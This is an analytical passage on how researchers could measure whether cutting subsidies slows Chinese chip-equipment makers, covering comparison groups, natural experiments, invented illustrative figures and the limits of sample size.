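Suppose two groups of product lines used to take six years to win a repeat order. One group then loses part of its funding, and its newer lines take seven and a half years, while newer lines in the other group take six and a half. The loss of funding added one year, because lines that kept their funding also took half a year longer.

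This comparison works only if the two groups were progressing similarly before the change. To check, researchers should plot both groups' progress for several years before it. If the group whose support was cut was already slowing down, the state may have cut the support because the group was doing badly.

The best changes in support to study are therefore those with causes unrelated to the company, and local budget problems are the most promising source. RAND reports that tighter local budgets after about 2021 or 2022 left less room for discretionary subsidies. A study could compare makers of the same type of machine in cities with severe and mild budget problems, much as Cheng and colleagues compared cities after the 2014 law. It would have to account for the possibility that local fabs also order fewer machines in cities with severe budget problems.

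The Big Fund's share sales are another natural experiment, though a bad one. The fund is selling part of its stake in Piotech, a successful equipment maker. It is also selling shares in the chip company Anlogic, which lost at least 230 million yuan in 2025, according to China Policy's *the Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*. It may have chosen Piotech because it succeeded and Anlogic because it didn't. The sales also take no cash from the companies, so they could show whether having the state as a shareholder is valuable, but not what happens when funding stops.

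#### Separating money from guaranteed orders

Subsidies and orders often come together, so the study needs companies that had one without the other. One company might get a large research grant while fabs can still freely buy foreign machines of the same type. Another might get little direct support but win orders because export controls removed its competitors. The table gives invented figures for the average time from the start of development to a repeat order.

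| | Without guaranteed orders | With guaranteed orders |
|---|---|---|
| Low subsidies | 8 years | 6 years |
| High subsidies | 7 years | 4 years |

In this example, high subsidies save one year without guaranteed orders and two years with them. Cutting subsidies would slow progress in both cases, but more where fabs were already committed to buying. If the figures in the bottom row were 8 and 6 instead, orders would explain all of the gain, and cutting subsidies would slow progress only if it also reduced orders.

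Sales outside China are a useful check on whether a Chinese machine is good, since foreign fabs do not have to follow Beijing's purchase guidance. Few Chinese machines have sold abroad so far, but foreign governments may discourage such purchases, so a lack of exports would not prove that a machine was bad.

#### How long to wait

A short study could easily miss the effect of subsidies on technical progress. Research described on the economics website VoxEU measured what happened to companies one and two years after guidance funds invested. That is long enough to see them hire people and build factories, but often too short to see a new machine enter mass production. In the first few years, successful and failed development projects both show up as rising costs.

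The study should report results for each year after the money arrived, for at least ten years where the data allow. It should keep recent product lines that have not yet won repeat orders and mark them as unfinished. If it counted only lines that had already won repeat orders, the newest ones would all look unusually quick to win them.

The industry is also small. Suppose researchers find 20 lines that lost support and 20 similar ones that did not, and the time to a repeat order typically varies by three years in either direction. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about two years. A study of this size would probably miss a six-month delay, even though a delay that long could be important. Adding parts suppliers would increase the sample, and detailed histories of individual machines could show how companies responded when money ran short.

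### What would show that cutting subsidies slows progress

The strongest evidence would be slower technical progress at companies that lost subsidies for reasons outside their control. Their machines would take longer to win repeat orders, or fall further behind foreign ones, than those of similar companies that kept their subsidies. The gap should appear only after the loss and be larger for companies that lost more. It should also remain when both groups have similar orders from fabs and similar access to foreign parts and experienced engineers.

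Researchers should also be able to see how the delay happened. If a company lost a tenth of its funding and then cancelled trials or dismissed engineers, the cut probably contributed to the delay. If it borrowed the missing amount, or cut only dividends and acquisitions, a later delay would more likely have another cause. Because other support can also replace a lost grant, the study must look at total support and not only at grants.

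Foreign governments are interested in taking subsidies away, and a finding that new subsidies speed companies up would not be enough to show how much this would slow them. The effect of removing a subsidy could be much smaller than the effect of granting it. A company can keep a laboratory that a grant paid for after the grant ends, and a firm with large savings may be barely affected by a cut.

Even a delay at the average company might not slow China down. If three firms are developing similar etching machines and the weakest two lose their funding, the third could still finish on time and hire the other two firms' engineers. The most important delay is to the first Chinese machine of each type that fabs willingly buy again. That delay is most likely in lithography, where few companies could take over a failed project, but lithography firms disclose the least about their finances.
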